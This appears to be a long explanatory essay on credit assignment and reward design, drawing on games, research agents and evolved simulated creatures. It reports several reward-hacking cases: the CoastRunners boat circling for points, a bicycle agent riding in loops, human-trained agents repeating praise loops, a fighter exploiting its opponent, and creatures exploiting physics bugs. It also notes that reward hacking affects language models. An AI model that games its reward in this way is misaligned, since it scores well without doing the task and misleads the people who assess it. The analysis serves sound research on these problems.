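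Another player in the thread had a cow that pulled up a bush and threw it at a villager. The player wanted it to stop pulling up bushes and slapped it three times. The cow then threw a second bush at some food and a third at a tree, and ate a fourth, and each time the player slapped it three times. If the game applied each slap only to the cow's last action, the cow was punished for four uses of a bush but never for pulling one up. The comment is partly a joke, so it doesn't establish what the cow learned, but the game's design allows this explanation.

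Teaching could also go well. In PC Gamer's *Black & White let us be flawed gods*, the writer's ape ate the character who gives the creature tutorials, and got a slap. It ate a pig and got a pat, then ate a villager and got another slap. These are good lessons because they reward or punish the same act depending on the victim. The ape was eating people soon after the player got it, so it had to learn to make an exception of them. It also used the village store as a toilet, and that habit apparently outlasted the training.

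Au (2001), in *Salon*'s *Playing God*, had a harder time training a tiger that also ate villagers. Neither punishment nor reward seemed to work. One possible reason is that a creature also learns from how well an action satisfies a desire, and eating a villager presumably relieves more hunger than eating a fence. Suppose each villager is worth +0.6 in relief from hunger and each slap −1.0, and both signals affect the same belief. If the tiger eats four villagers and the player slaps it for two of them, the total is still +0.4 in favor of eating villagers.

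Au eventually saw the tiger pick up a villager, pat her on the head and put her down again, and took this as a breakthrough. It may have been, but a creature that chooses among several actions would occasionally make a gentle gesture even without training.

Au warned that creatures that watched the player throw trees to the villagers might end up throwing villagers. This is plausibly a learned mistake, because the player could have been demonstrating either how to supply wood or how to throw things. To confirm it, someone would have to raise a second creature that never saw the demonstration and compare how many villagers each creature threw.

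Au also mentioned reports of creatures that became so altruistic that they spent all their time feeding villagers and starved. These reports are second-hand, but the perceptrons could produce this outcome. In the earlier example, praise raised the weight on the villagers' need to 1.0. Suppose the player has also slapped the creature for eating the villagers' grain, and the weight on its lack of energy has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4. Even when the creature has no energy left, its hunger is only 0.64, while its desire to help is still 0.70. It therefore keeps helping the villagers until it starves, even though each lesson was reasonable when the player gave it.

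A villager whom the player sets down next to a tree will chop wood until he dies, unless something interrupts him. This looks like the same self-sacrifice, but villagers don't learn. Wexler traces their behavior to a lookup table, so the cause is a programmed rule with no stopping condition. The death alone doesn't show whether the behavior was learned or programmed, and the lack of a rule making creatures eat before they starve would also explain the altruists' behavior.

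The story of the heated rock, by contrast, is harder to believe once one knows how the creatures were designed. Molyneux told GameSpot, days before the game was finished, that the burned creature was his own wolf and that the one that heated the rock belonged to Andy Robson, the head of testing. But according to Wexler, the creatures could not plan sequences of actions. They looked up an action that suited their current desire. Heating a rock so that a rival will burn its hands on it later requires a plan. Like the creature that tried to eat its own leg, the rock-heater probably didn't learn the lesson attributed to it.

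### A creature that learned from dying

Anark's *Galapagos* came out in the United States on 15 October 1997, according to The Cutting Room Floor's page on the game. Its insect-like robot, Mendel, walks by itself through a world of cliffs, acid pits and lasers. The player can prod Mendel left or right and operate the machinery around it, but cannot steer it directly. Mendel has no teacher who might slap it at the wrong moment. When it dies, it comes back with its learning intact and should be less likely to make the same mistake.

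Anark named its technology Non-stationary Entropic Reduction Mapping. According to the manual, which GameSpot's *Galapagos* review quotes, controllers inside Mendel convert input from its sensors into behavior, such as turning to avoid an obstacle. This description doesn't explain how a death changes the controllers. The manual also warns that repeated failures make Mendel "more neurotic and cagey", which the reviewer took to mean even harder to get where you want it to go.

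Breeden's *Galapagos makes a new(born) splash in industry* reports that Mendel sometimes walked in circles or went the wrong way, and that letting it die was at times the only way to teach it the right one. If it died too often, it refused to move at all or ran off in random directions. MobyGames' *Galapagos* (2002) also describes Mendel as growing "more neurotic", but all three accounts use the manual's adjective, so they aren't independent observations. Breeden's two symptoms are the best evidence of what happened on the screen.

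Simple learning would produce both symptoms. If Mendel has died moving in every direction but never from standing still, it will prefer to stand still. If the program forces it to move anyway, all the directions look about equally bad, and small random differences determine which one it takes.

Death shows precisely when something went wrong but gives little information about what. If Mendel steps off a ledge and falls, it could learn to avoid that ledge, to avoid all ledges, or to avoid stepping off before the moving platform arrives. Only the last lesson is useful, because the way out often leads across a gap. A commenter in the Slashdot thread raised the same problem for shooting games, where a character that picks up armor and dies a moment later may learn to avoid armor.

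Players also sometimes killed Mendel by accident. GameSpot's reviewer complained that the camera kept swinging round while the mouse pointer stayed where it was, which made it easy to switch on a laser unintentionally. A death like that punishes Mendel for walking where the player wanted it to walk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful crossing is worth +1, a death is worth −10, and 95 percent of crossings succeed. The average crossing is then worth +0.45, so Mendel ought to cross. But if its first attempt happens to end in death, its estimate is −10, and it would need eleven safe crossings to bring the average above zero, which it won't attempt. The creature that stopped attacking weak towns learned the same kind of wrong lesson from a much smaller punishment.

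Anark advertised Mendel's nervousness in the manual and so may have considered it a feature, but it was a nuisance for players trying to get Mendel through a maze. MobyGames lists an average critics' score of 66 percent for Galapagos, from 16 ratings. GameSpot's reviewer found the puzzles engrossing at times but eventually cursed Mendel.

### What people mean by a reward

Better timing would fix only part of this problem. Learning programs usually treat a reward as feedback on what they have just done, but in two research projects, ordinary people training a program also used rewards for other purposes.

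Isbell and colleagues put a program called Cobot into LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. Cobot could propose a topic, introduce people to each other or comment on what was going on, and users could type commands to reward or punish it. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2001) reports 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months, or about a dozen per user. Since different people wanted different things, Cobot kept a separate estimate of what each user liked, and for some users it learned clear preferences.

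Yet the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues did not conclude that Cobot was getting worse, because people lost interest in training it once the novelty had worn off, even if it was doing what they liked. A designer who judged Cobot by its reward would have called the project a failure, and a program that treated silence as mild disapproval would have unlearned its best behavior. Players of *Black & White* probably also slap a new creature for bad habits far more reliably than they praise an old one for good behavior they have seen many times.

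Thomaz and Breazeal built Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated kitchen in which a robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. The trainer drags a bar up or down to give a reward between −1 and +1, and can attach the reward to a particular object. In a first study with 18 people, most sometimes rewarded an object that Sophie had not used yet, such as an empty bowl on the shelf. They meant that she should pick up the bowl next, but the program applied the reward to what she had already done. This early praise therefore reinforced actions that came before the intended one, whereas a late slap punishes whatever came after the offense, or whatever the program counts as finished.

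People also gave more reward than punishment, even early on, when Sophie was getting most things wrong. They seemed to be encouraging it, but a program that treats encouragement as approval will repeat its mistakes.

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave people a second channel. By clicking on an object, they could direct Sophie's attention to it without rewarding anything. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) compares people who had this option with people who could only give rewards:

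| Average per person | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training rounds | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions by Sophie | 816 | 368 |
| Failed rounds | 18.9 | 11.8 |

With guidance, training took about half as long, though the kind of learning was the same. Guidance removes a wrong lesson because people no longer have to use rewards to show Sophie what to choose next. It also spares her a lot of pointless exploring. The table can't show how much of the time saved came from each effect.

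Another change had Sophie look at the objects it was choosing between before it acted, and take longer when it was unsure. People could then see what it was about to do, and they gave more guidance when Sophie needed it and less when it didn't. In another version, Sophie undid its last action when punished, if it could, as many people seemed to expect. If it undid the wrong thing, they would see at once that it had misunderstood them.

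### Showing the player the lesson

Lionhead, the studio behind *Black & White*, first made the teaching harder with the expansion *Creature Isle*, which gives the player's creature a pet chicken that follows it around and learns from it. A misunderstanding between player and creature can lead to another between creature and chicken, and the player has to work out where the lesson went wrong. Glidden's *Black & White* review (2003) called the idea interesting but as frustrating as it was satisfying, and complained that the monkey would understand something while the chicken didn't.

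In GameSpot's *Black & White 2 Updated Q&A*, Molyneux counted the creature learning system among the flawed parts of the first game. In the sequel, players would be able to see the creature's thoughts, teach it a specific lesson, and later teach it something different. This leaves credit assignment, the problem of working out which action a reward or punishment is for, to the player, who alone knows the answer. A player who sees that a slap is about to count against attacking weak enemy towns can wait, or slap the creature for the intended action.

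The drawback is that players can teach only lessons that the game can display. A GameSpot user complained in a review that Lionhead had made the creatures less sophisticated. Neither one player's complaint nor Molyneux's statements promoting an unfinished game are good evidence of whether the sequel's creatures learned fewer wrong lessons. But the same approach helped in Sophie's Kitchen, and it addresses the complaint about the creature that ate when it was tired.

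Steve Grand, who designed the norns, is still working on credit assignment in Phantasia, a project he describes as more about neuroscience than evolution. Phantasia's *Project Dashboard* lists a fix for a bug in which "Affect input wasn't always applied to the action that most likely caused it." Affect is the good or bad signal that a creature learns from. The same build rewrites this part of the learning to use short-term and long-term memory, as the norns' links already did in 1996. According to the notes, reinforcement will be more accurate, but they don't include a comparison of creatures before and after the change.

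Another change listed in the notes may matter as much. The creatures' attention now depends more on how noticeable a thing is and less on how good or bad it seems to them. A creature that mostly looks at what it already likes has few chances to learn that it was wrong about other things, which is how Mendel ended up standing still.

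## Scoring points without doing the task

Players of *Black & White* and *Galapagos* often rewarded or punished something they had not meant to. But an agent can receive every reward on time, connect it to the right action and still never do the task. Most learning programs are designed to maximize total reward, and sometimes collecting small rewards over and over adds up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

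### When a loop beats the goal

Programs usually give a reward less weight the later it comes. For each step of delay, they multiply it by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two.

Suppose an agent earns a reward r at every step forever, and let V be the total discounted value. After the first reward, the agent faces the same endless future, which is worth γV because it starts one step later. So V = r + γV, which gives V = r/(1 − γ). One point per step forever is worth 10 points if γ is 0.9 and 100 points if γ is 0.99.

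Suppose the agent can now either earn 1 point per step by walking in a circle, or walk to a goal that gives 50 points on the tenth step and ends the game. The agent discounts those 50 points nine times, so going to the goal is worth 50 × γ⁹.

| Discount factor | Circling for ever | Going to the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | Circle |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19.4 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 100 | 45.7 | Circle |

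The short-sighted agent circles because the goal is too far away to matter, while the far-sighted agent circles because finishing would stop its reward. Each time the far-sighted agent compares finishing with circling, circling comes out ahead, so it never finishes.

Raising the prize helps only if it reaches about 110 points when the discount factor γ is 0.99, or more than 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Without discounting, no prize is large enough. A time limit caps what the agent can earn by circling, but an agent with 400 steps and no discounting will still circle for 390 of them and then walk to the goal, scoring 440 points instead of 50.

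### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometer away. An agent that steers at random will almost never get that far, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. Adding intermediate rewards like this is called reward shaping.

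The reinforcement function had no penalty for riding away from the goal, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' explanation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

Suppose the agent earns a point for each meter it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 meters, it gets about 60 meters closer on one half of each lap and moves the same distance away on the other half, so each lap earns about 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, which is less than the roughly 1,020 points it earns from 17 laps.

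The bicycle's trainers added the faulty reward themselves, but in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* it was already part of the game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the others. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on the score. The agent found a lagoon with three targets and turned in a wide circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

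OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that the score would reflect racing ability. Anyone who read only the benchmark results would have thought this agent was an excellent racer. The boat became a standard example of reward hacking, which companies now also face with language models.

OpenAI suggested three fixes. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. It could train on many similar games and learn that the goal of a race is usually to finish. Or people could judge its behavior. OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from circling. In the post, OpenAI did not report testing any of these fixes on the boat.

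### Praise that adds up

Human feedback would probably have helped with the boat, since few people would have approved of it catching fire. But an agent trained on praise can also get stuck repeating whatever behavior earns it.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had 42 people train a simulated robot to cross a small grid. The shortest route took 19 steps. The trainers pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another for a punishment of 1. The program learned to predict each trainer's feedback, then chose actions that would earn the most predicted reward. Different trainers got programs with different discount factors, and the more weight a program gave to future reward, the less often its trainer got it to the goal.

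Afterwards they searched for loops in what each program had learned about its trainer's feedback. For 35 of the 42 trainers, at least one loop earned more reward than punishment. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half had created such a loop.

The main reason seems to be that people like to encourage, as Sophie's trainers did. In two earlier experiments by Knox and Stone, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment. Eight of those trainers were teaching programs that could not clear ten lines in a game of *Tetris*. If the praise around a loop averages half a point per step and γ is 0.99, the loop is worth 50 points, which is more than the robot gets from a single press of the reward key when it reaches the goal.

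Knox and Stone also used recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught a program to drive a car out of a valley. A program that maximized the predicted feedback, without discounting later rewards, did as badly as possible with all 19 sets, yet it collected more predicted reward than a program that maximized only the next reward. All five of the agents they watched were going round in loops. As with Cobot's falling reward, the change in reward was not a reliable sign of how well the program was doing.

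The simplest fix is to set γ to zero, so that the program maximizes only the feedback for its next action. This worked best in both experiments. But the program then learns which moves its trainer likes rather than where the trainer wants it to go. If somebody blocks the usual route, nothing in its training leads it to look for another.

In a later paper, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone tried a different fix. Their program treated reaching the goal as one more step in a continuing task, so finishing no longer cut off future praise. This reduced the problem and sometimes solved it, but the problem came back when the program mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one, as a program in a large world might have to.

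Perhaps the trainers hadn't noticed that their feedback created loops worth repeating. An experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) bears on this. In it, 39 people saw cartoon dogs that were supposed to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden. After each dog took one step, the person responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. The participants also said which mixtures of scolding, shocks, praise and treats a dog would like on balance. By those answers, 36 of them had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. In one loop, the dog walked up the path, cut back through the garden to the start and set off again. People punished it for entering the garden, but praised it for leaving and for walking up the path. On average the lap earned it 1.2 points, on a scale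 where a few treats were worth 1.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people each train one dog for ten game days. Some dogs maximized reward, while others treated each reward or punishment as a sign of whether that step was the one the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that read feedback as a sign learned to go into the house reliably. The reward-maximizing dogs tended to walk around on the path collecting praise. Cutting the praise for steps along the path would have ended this loop, but their trainers did not do so.

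In simulations, the reward-maximizing dogs learned the whole task when the trainer gave a large reward for entering the house and otherwise only punished mistakes. People don't naturally teach this way. They use praise to tell the learner that a step was right, and a learner that tries to collect as much praise as possible can be correct about every step and still not learn the task as a whole.

### Charging for the way back

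The bicycle earned points for approaching the goal and paid nothing for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what it should pay. The designer gives each state s, meaning each situation the agent can be in, a score Φ(s), called its potential. States closer to the goal might get higher scores. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

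F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

In the table, an agent loops through three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and γ is 0.9. The table compares the potential-based reward with a bonus like the bicycle's, which rewards progress but doesn't penalize moving back.

| Move | Progress bonus | Discounted to start of lap | F | Discounted to start of lap |
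|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3.00 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.70 |
| B to C | 3 | 2.70 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 2.16 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.00 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6.0 | −4.86 |
| Whole lap | | 5.70 | | 0.00 |

Circling forever is worth 5.7/(1 − 0.9³), or about 21 points, with the progress bonus, and nothing with the potential-based reward.

Other potentials would give the same result, as the sum for one lap shows:

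[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(A) − Φ(C)] = γ³Φ(A) − Φ(A)

The potentials of B and C cancel. If the agent repeats the lap forever, the terms left over from each lap also cancel, and the total is −Φ(A). An agent that goes from A to a goal with a potential of zero also collects −Φ(A), whatever route it takes. This total is 0 here, and it would be −3 for an agent starting at B. The extra reward therefore changes the value of every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so it cannot change which route is best.

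The core of the theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Ng and colleagues also showed that any added reward without this form could make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives these rewards learns exactly as it would without them if it had started with the potentials as its first estimates of how good each state is. The rewards are a hint about where to look, which the agent's experience can override. A norn's instincts have a similar purpose.

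Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of reward in two small grid worlds, one with a gap in a wall and the other with a gap in a line of lava. They gave 20 agents a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 learned the task, and their final policies looped in nearly every attempt. Another 20 agents received the same distance information through a potential-based reward, and 17 of them learned the task.

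### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't cover what an agent does before it finds that policy. For example, Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential at −1 at the start and let it rise towards 0 at the goal. To keep the guarantee, the potential has to be 0 wherever an attempt ends, including in lava. An agent halfway to the goal therefore earned about 0.5 for stepping into lava, but at most about 0.12 for a step in the right direction.

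The extra rewards add up to the same total whether an attempt ends in death or at the goal, so the reward for the goal itself still makes reaching it the better choice. But an agent can't learn this until it has reached the goal. Early in training, agents guided by straight-line distance died in 53 percent of their attempts, compared with 22.5 percent for agents without shaping.

The hint also has to be a good one. A hint based on straight-line distance pointed agents across the lava, and they learned no faster than agents with no hint. A hint based on the shortest safe path led agents to the gap, and they eventually reached the goal 93 percent of the time, against 76 percent for agents without shaping. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agents' view in the world with the wall, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path hint got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 agents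 without shaping learned. The theorem rules out loops for an agent that finds the best policy, but these agents did not find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the loops came from a small bonus that the formula gives at every step far from the goal. Reversing the bonus did not remove the loops, and their cause is still unknown.

A reward without the guarantee can still work. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* points out that most of the successful robots trained by reward used simpler kinds of shaping. By watching the agent, designers can often find a loop that keeps earning it reward, then remove that loop by hand.

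Language models that write reward functions need the same supervision. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for agents in grid worlds similar to those above. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which an agent can keep collecting bonuses without completing the task. A bonus gives the agent a reason to take longer if it can be collected at every step, but not if it can be collected only once, such as for picking up a key. In one world with lava, agents succeeded 38 percent of the time with the model's rewards and 64 percent with the original reward alone, though results varied widely between runs.

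Wang and colleagues then sent the model a report on how training had gone and asked it to revise the reward. In a task about finding a key, average success rose from 31 to 87 percent. Much of this kind of improvement came from simply telling the model about the common faults, which suggests that a checklist of them would help human designers too.

The theorem's most important limit is that potential-based shaping preserves whatever goal the designer wrote down, even a wrong one. DeepMind (2020) described the targets in *CoastRunners* as shaping rewards that changed the best policy because they were not potential-based. That would fully explain the failure if the agent had also received a large reward for finishing, but its only reward was the game's score, which came from the targets. If OpenAI had turned the points for targets into potential-based rewards, every route would have earned the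 same, so the reward would not have favored circling or any other behavior. For the change to help, OpenAI would first have had to add a reward for finishing the race.

### A fighter and its predictable opponent

Sometimes the reward is right and the agent still learns something of little use, because its training opponent has a weakness.

*Tao Feng* is a fighting game that came out for the Xbox in 2003. Graepel, Herbrich and Gold (2004), in *Learning to Fight*, added a learning agent to it at Microsoft Research and had it fight the game's built-in opponent, which followed hand-written rules. They tried two rewards, both calculated from the health that each fighter lost:

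- Aggressive: 0.7 × opponent's loss − 0.3 × own loss
- Aikido: −0.5 × (opponent's loss + own loss)

The aggressive reward is flawed because the agent can earn a positive reward while taking twice as much damage as it deals. If the opponent loses 50 points of health and the agent loses 100, the agent earns 35 − 30 = 5 points. A designer who wanted the agent to win fights would have to check the fights as well as the reward.

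In practice the agent had the opposite problem at first. An agent that picked moves at random lost about 1 point of reward per second. When set to explore little, the learning agent cut this loss to 0.2, but it mostly used defensive moves despite its aggressive reward, because it had found something that worked fairly well and seldom tried anything else. With more exploration it learned more slowly, but it discovered the value of attacking around episode 30,000 and ended up gaining 0.1 points per second.

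The aikido reward penalizes damage to either fighter, so the best possible score is zero. The agent reached it by combining sidesteps and blocks. Unlike the *Quake III* bots in the legend, this agent did learn not to fight, because any damage lowered its score.

Graepel and colleagues described the agent's policy as a simple, repeated pattern that exploited a gap in the built-in opponent's rules, not as mastery of self-defense. A human opponent would presumably notice the pattern after a while and change tactics. The agent had never faced an opponent that could do this, so its perfect score is little evidence of how it would do against one. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents later exploited gaps in the simulated physics of their world.

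The researchers suggested that a studio could use this behavior to test its own game, by running learning agents against the built-in opponents before release to find their weak points. Reward hacking would then be the goal, and the programmers would fix the opponents instead of the agents.

### Racing to win without ramming

Gran Turismo Sophy faced both problems, since a racing driver needs a reward that covers more than speed and must handle opponents it has never met. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) rewarded Sophy for progress along the track and penalized it for leaving the track, hitting walls and sliding. Sophy also earned reward when it gained ground on a nearby car and lost reward when that car gained ground on it. Without that loss, Sophy could have collected extra reward by repeatedly dropping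 back and overtaking the same car, much as the bicycle did by circling.

Fair driving was harder to express as a number. In their abstract, quoted by Inverse, Wurman and colleagues call the rules of sportsmanship in racing important but under-specified. Two cars can touch without either driver being at fault, and people often disagree about who caused a crash. The team used several penalties, including one for any collision, one for hitting another car from behind and one for unsporting contact.

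The size of such a penalty matters. Suppose ramming a car out of the way gains 5 points, so the penalty for a collision has to be more than 5. Suppose also that trying to overtake cleanly gains 4 points on average before penalties, but one attempt in ten ends in an accidental collision. If the penalty is more than 40, overtaking isn't worth the risk, and the agent will sit behind slower cars for the whole race. Any penalty between 5 and 40 gives the right behavior. In heavy traffic, where half of all attempts might end in a collision, the penalty would have to be between 5 and 8. An agent trained with a penalty of 20 would then race well on an open track but avoid overtaking in heavy traffic.

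The risk of a collision also depends on who else is driving. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself may expect the car ahead to brake as late as it would, and so run into a person who brakes earlier. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained Sophy against varied opponents and in varied racing situations. A trick that works on only one opponent earns little in this kind of training, which the *Tao Feng* fighter did not have.

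Sophy raced some of the world's best *Gran Turismo* players twice, in July and October 2021, according to The Decoder. It was faster than they were in time trials, with no other cars on the track. But when they raced together in July, a team of four Sophy cars lost to four human drivers by 70 points to 86. In October, Sophy's team won by 104 to 52.

Between the two events, Wurman and colleagues enlarged Sophy's neural network, revised its training, made small changes to its inputs and rewards, and improved the set of opponents it trained against. As with the repaired norn genomes, too many things changed at once to tell from the results which mattered most. The improved opponents may have mattered most, because Sophy was already fast enough in July, but a larger network could also have helped it handle traffic.

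Sony has since put Sophy into *Gran Turismo 7*, first in a temporary event in February 2023 and then as a regular opponent that November. The Power Pack, a paid add-on from December 2025, uses a version called Sophy 3.0. Most players would have no chance against the driver that won in October 2021, so an opponent for the released game has to be one that ordinary people enjoy racing against, which the champions' races did not measure.

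## Evolved creatures that exploit their simulated world

The *Tao Feng* fighter got its perfect score from a gap in its opponent's rules. Evolved creatures can also benefit from flaws in the simulated world itself, such as a mistake in how the program calculates motion.

Evolution in a computer keeps whatever scores well or reproduces, whether or not it does so in the way the designer intended. Suppose one creature in a thousand moves in a way that triggers an error in the simulated physics, and the error lets it leave twice as many offspring as the others. After ten generations, its descendants make up about half the population. This can happen without the creatures or the designer noticing the error.

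In some simulated worlds, the program scores creatures on a stated fitness measure, such as speed, and breeds from the highest scorers. In others, such as the one where pets evolved to eat berries, survival is the only test. A stated measure gives the designer a task to compare the creatures' behavior with. Without one, the creatures have no task to cheat at, but the world's rules still favor some ways of life over others, and the designer may not know which.

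### Falling over instead of walking

Karl Sims's virtual creatures were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks drove their joints. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes testing several hundred at a time on tasks such as swimming or moving over land, then breeding from the best.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from people who ran experiments like these, and Sims is one of its co-authors. On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. At first, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies rather than legs. They moved by falling over, and some somersaulted to get further.

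When a rigid pole 10 meters tall falls over, its middle moves 5 meters sideways, which averages half a meter per second over a 10-second test. A 20-meter pole averages one meter per second. A creature with its first crude muscles might shuffle at a tenth of that speed, so it leaves no descendants that could improve on its movement. Growing taller is also a simpler change, because it only requires resizing a block, while walking requires several joints to move in the right order.

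To keep creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims let each one collapse before the test began. The program switched off friction and muscles until the creature's center of mass stopped sinking, then measured its speed. A pole-shaped creature was already lying flat by then, so it scored nothing.

Swimmers found a different source of speed. Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which moves everything forward in short time steps and treats speed and force as constant during each step. Consider a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. Let x be its position, v its speed, ω (omega) how rapidly it swings and Δt the length of a step. Euler's method calculates the next position and speed as:

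x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values gives:

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + ω²Δt²)(v² + ω²x²)

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by slightly more than 1, although nothing has supplied any. In a hundred steps, the energy of a slow swing with ωΔt = 0.01 grows by 1 percent, while that of a fast swing with ωΔt = 0.3 grows more than five-thousandfold. Simulated water would absorb some of this energy, but the error still favors rapid movement. Creatures that quickly twitched small body parts benefited from it and shot through the water at impossible speeds. Sims later used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

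Jumpers exploited a mistake in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed this too. The project's website links to a video of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating, so the evidence for creatures like these doesn't rest only on people's memories decades later.

The falling poles obeyed the laws of physics, and the fault was in what Sims measured. Changing the measure would not have fixed the twitching swimmers, because Sims did want swimming speed, and they gained it by breaking the laws of physics. A designer who isn't sure which fault is present can rerun the same creature with a much shorter time step. A twitching swimmer will lose most of its speed, but a falling pole will still fall.

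### Later creatures, and a cure that needed a cure

Changing the measure can create another loophole. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jumped, so he measured the height a creature's center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. A motionless tower scores zero on this measure because its lowest block doesn't rise.

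Some of the new scores were nearly ten times as high. Lehman and colleagues recount that Krcah understood them only by watching the creatures. Each had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up behind it, so the block that had started lowest ended up high in the air without a jump.

Faulty physics also reappeared when Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their bottom cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact, and the program then pushed them out with a force that took no energy from the creature. This made the creatures vibrate rapidly across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with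 the ground and changed how the program chose its time step. Checking the physics formulas alone would not have revealed the fault, because it came from a shortcut in how often the program applied them.

Evolution is also less likely to go wrong if the designer asks for one small skill at a time. In *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013) noted that in 19 years nobody had clearly surpassed the range of behavior of Sims's creatures, which could at best follow a light. They wrote a syllabus of ten skills, which began with moving forward, turning left and right, and turning towards a light, and ended with choosing whether to attack a target or run from it. After a creature evolved each skill, the program locked the part of the brain that controlled it, so that later evolution could use the skill but not alter it. The resulting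 creature had roughly twice as many distinguishable behaviors as earlier ones.

Locking learned skills prevents new lessons from overwriting old ones, as happened to the norns in *Creatures 3*, but it would also preserve a bad solution. If a creature met the goal of moving forward by vibrating through the floor, every later skill would depend on that error. Ten small measures are easier to check than one large one, but somebody has to check each of them before locking the result.

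### Parasites in a world with no score

Thomas Ray's Tierra has no fitness measure. Its creatures are programs that share a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started each run with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. When memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make errors. The programs mutate through occasional random changes to their instructions.

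The 80-instruction ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its size, and reserves a block of memory that big. It then runs its copy procedure, which fills the block one instruction at a time. Each marker is a pattern of four digits, such as 1110 at the ancestor's end and 1100 at the start of the copy procedure.

These two markers differ by one digit. If a mutation turns the copy procedure's marker into 1110, the program reads it as the end marker, measures itself as 45 instructions long, and copies only those 45. The offspring has no copy procedure, so it ought to be sterile.

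Tierra prevents programs from writing in each other's memory, but they can still run each other's instructions. When the short program looks for a copy procedure, the search continues into the surrounding memory, and the program uses a neighbor's procedure if it finds one. Ray called such programs parasites. They don't damage their hosts, but they compete with them for space, and they have less to copy. The ancestor executes 813 instructions for each offspring after its first, or about ten for every instruction copied. At that rate, a parasite needs to execute little more than half as many per offspring.

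Parasites can't take over completely, because when hosts become rare, most parasites have no copy procedure within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, which move them up the reaper's list, and the hosts recover.

Some programs with 79 instructions could resist parasites. When Ray put a parasite between two of them, it reproduced for a while before its line died out, whereas with the ancestor it survived indefinitely. A text in the archive of the arts festival Ars Electronica describes one form of immunity. A program normally measures itself once and stores its position and size for all its later copies. An immune host doesn't keep this record and measures itself again before each copy. A parasite that runs the host's code loses its record of its own position and size. Measuring again takes the host extra time. Ray's ancestor had to execute 839 instructions to produce its first offspring,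 26 more than for later ones, largely because of the measuring. If immune hosts take about as long to measure themselves, each later copy takes them roughly 3 percent longer, which is worthwhile when parasites are common but wasteful when there are none.

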